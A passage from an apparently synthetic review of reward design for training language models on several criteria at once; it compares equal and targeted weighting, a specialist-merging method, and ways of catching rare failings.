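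| Starting model | Emphasised criterion | Equal weights, two runs | Triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.869, 0.926 | 0.662 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.923, 0.934 | 0.813 |
| | Semantic | 0.592, 0.594 | 0.564 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.881 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.922, 0.923 | 0.946 |
| | Semantic | 0.584, 0.567 | 0.548 |
| Llama, original | Syntactic | 0.839, 0.664 | 0.769 |
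| | Pragmatic | 0.937, 0.885 | 0.929 |
| | Semantic | 0.577, 0.546 | 0.588 |
| Qwen, original | Syntactic | 0.895, 0.875 | 0.898 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.904, 0.920 | 0.938 |
| | Semantic | 0.609, 0.601 | 0.594 |

Giving semantic quality more weight in the reward lowered it for both fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned Llama did worse on whichever criterion the researchers emphasised. With the emphasis on semantics, it also produced only 38 valid diagrams for 105 descriptions, compared with 102 in the equal-weight reference run.

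Rombach and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusions that equal weighting consistently beats targeted weighting and that emphasising a criterion fails to improve it. Triple weight beat both equal-weight runs in four of the twelve cases and did worse than both in five. Qwen's improvement in pragmatic quality after fine-tuning was statistically significant.

Chance can change the results considerably. With the original Llama model, two equal-weight runs with identical rewards led to syntactic scores of 0.839 and 0.664, and to 39 and 88 valid diagrams. The researchers trained each configuration once, and their significance tests account for variation between test descriptions but not between training runs. Only the fall in fine-tuned Llama's syntactic score, to 0.662, is clearly larger than the gap between those two runs.

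The study also kept all three criteria in every reward, so it compares weights and doesn't show whether fewer criteria would have worked better. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that a low score on a criterion means its weight is too small. Semantic quality may have been low because matching a reference diagram is hard to learn from a few samples per prompt, and a larger weight doesn't make good samples more common.

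### Training criteria separately

When criteria compete within one update, developers can also train on them at different times, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards. Later training can undo the effects of earlier training, however, and Huang and colleagues' policy lost helpfulness when they trained it this way.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, train a separate specialist for each criterion and then merge them. Their motivation is that a pass-or-fail format check rarely distinguishes the rollouts in a group, while a graded accuracy score usually does. The method has two stages:

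1. Starting from the same model, it trains one specialist with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and another with the weights reversed.
2. It trains a new policy on its own rollouts. At each token, the policy learns to imitate an equal mixture of the two specialists' predictions, while GDPO also trains it on the equally weighted reward.

The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call external tools. The accuracy score could range from −3 to 3. API-Bank is a separate test of tool use.

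| Training | Accuracy score | Correct format | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal weights | 1.737 | 5.0% | 79.4% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy specialist | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| Format specialist | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| Merged policy | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

The merged policy used the right format far more often than either method with equal weights. But the format specialist had already achieved this with a slightly higher accuracy score, so changing the weights was enough on the original task. Targeted weighting succeeded here because emphasising the criterion that the model failed fixed the failing with no visible loss elsewhere. Merging showed a benefit only on API-Bank.

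It is also unclear whether a remedy is needed. Liu and colleagues' model of the same size, trained on the same two kinds of score, used the correct format more than three quarters of the time under both methods. Differences in the training set-up or the test may therefore explain the failure at equal weights. With 3 billion parameters, GRPO, GDPO and the merged policy all reached 97.5%. Wang and colleagues report that for helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict more, the merged policies beat both specialists on a safety benchmark with all three base models they tried. Training the specialists first also multiplies the compute required, since a developer with ten criteria would need ten specialists.

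### Failings nobody has noticed

A targeted reward gives no protection against a failing that nobody has seen. Baldo and colleagues concede that their method cannot prevent a habit from appearing, because it reacts only to what the policy has already written. Frequent habits are easy to catch this way. A proposal requires a fault to appear under at least two prompts in a sample of 32 rollouts. If 10% of replies had the fault, independently of the prompt, 84% of samples would meet this requirement. The share would fall to 47% if 5% of replies had the fault, and to 4% if 1% did.

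If a counselling model gave dangerous advice in one reply out of a thousand, the fault would probably go undetected. Over the 40 samples in a run of 200 steps, the chance of seeing it under two prompts in the same sample is about 2%. Yet it matters far more than starting replies with "Okay". For rare and serious failings, a developer needs prompts designed to provoke them, or a criterion added in advance. Defenders of broad rewards have a strong point here, because a developer who waited for evidence of harm would add the criterion only after the harm had happened.

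A model used to look for failings will also miss some. If it resembles the judge that scores the answers, it may miss the same ones, as Gehrmann's two reasoning models did. It would help to have people read a random sample of answers, particularly those with high rewards.

### When patches add up to a broad reward

Targeted criteria also accumulate. In the counselling run, the language model found 20 habits to penalize. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and so did their penalties, but the most common habits persisted at a low level, so the list tended to grow. A reward built entirely from observed failings can end up much like a broad one, with the same problems. If the judge wrongly detects each of 20 habits in 2% of answers, and its errors are independent, about a third of answers lose points for a habit they don't contain.

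The list still differs from one written in advance, because every item corresponds to something the policy did. A developer can fix the list's length, as *DR Tulu* does for its evolving items, so that each new item replaces an old one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal for updating a proxy also swaps attributes in and out instead of adding them. But dropping a penalty removes the pressure against the habit it targeted, and the habit can return if the reward model still favours it.

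Each of these methods kept a broader reward and added a narrower one. ArtifactReward worked alongside rewards for beauty and accuracy, the counselling penalties corrected a reward model trained on psychologists' overall preferences, and the evolving rubrics supplemented a fixed list for each question. Their success supports adding a criterion for an observed failing, but provides little evidence about the effect of removing the others.

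The most useful missing experiment for the dispute over breadth is a counselling run that starts with all 20 penalties in place. If it did as well as the run in which they were discovered one at a time, the timing of a criterion's entry into the reward would not matter, and a developer could reuse the list for the next model. If it did worse, penalties for habits the policy doesn't yet have would be doing harm, as critics of broad rewards expect. Reuse would probably have limits in either case, since the policy trained on the retrained reward model developed mostly different habits.
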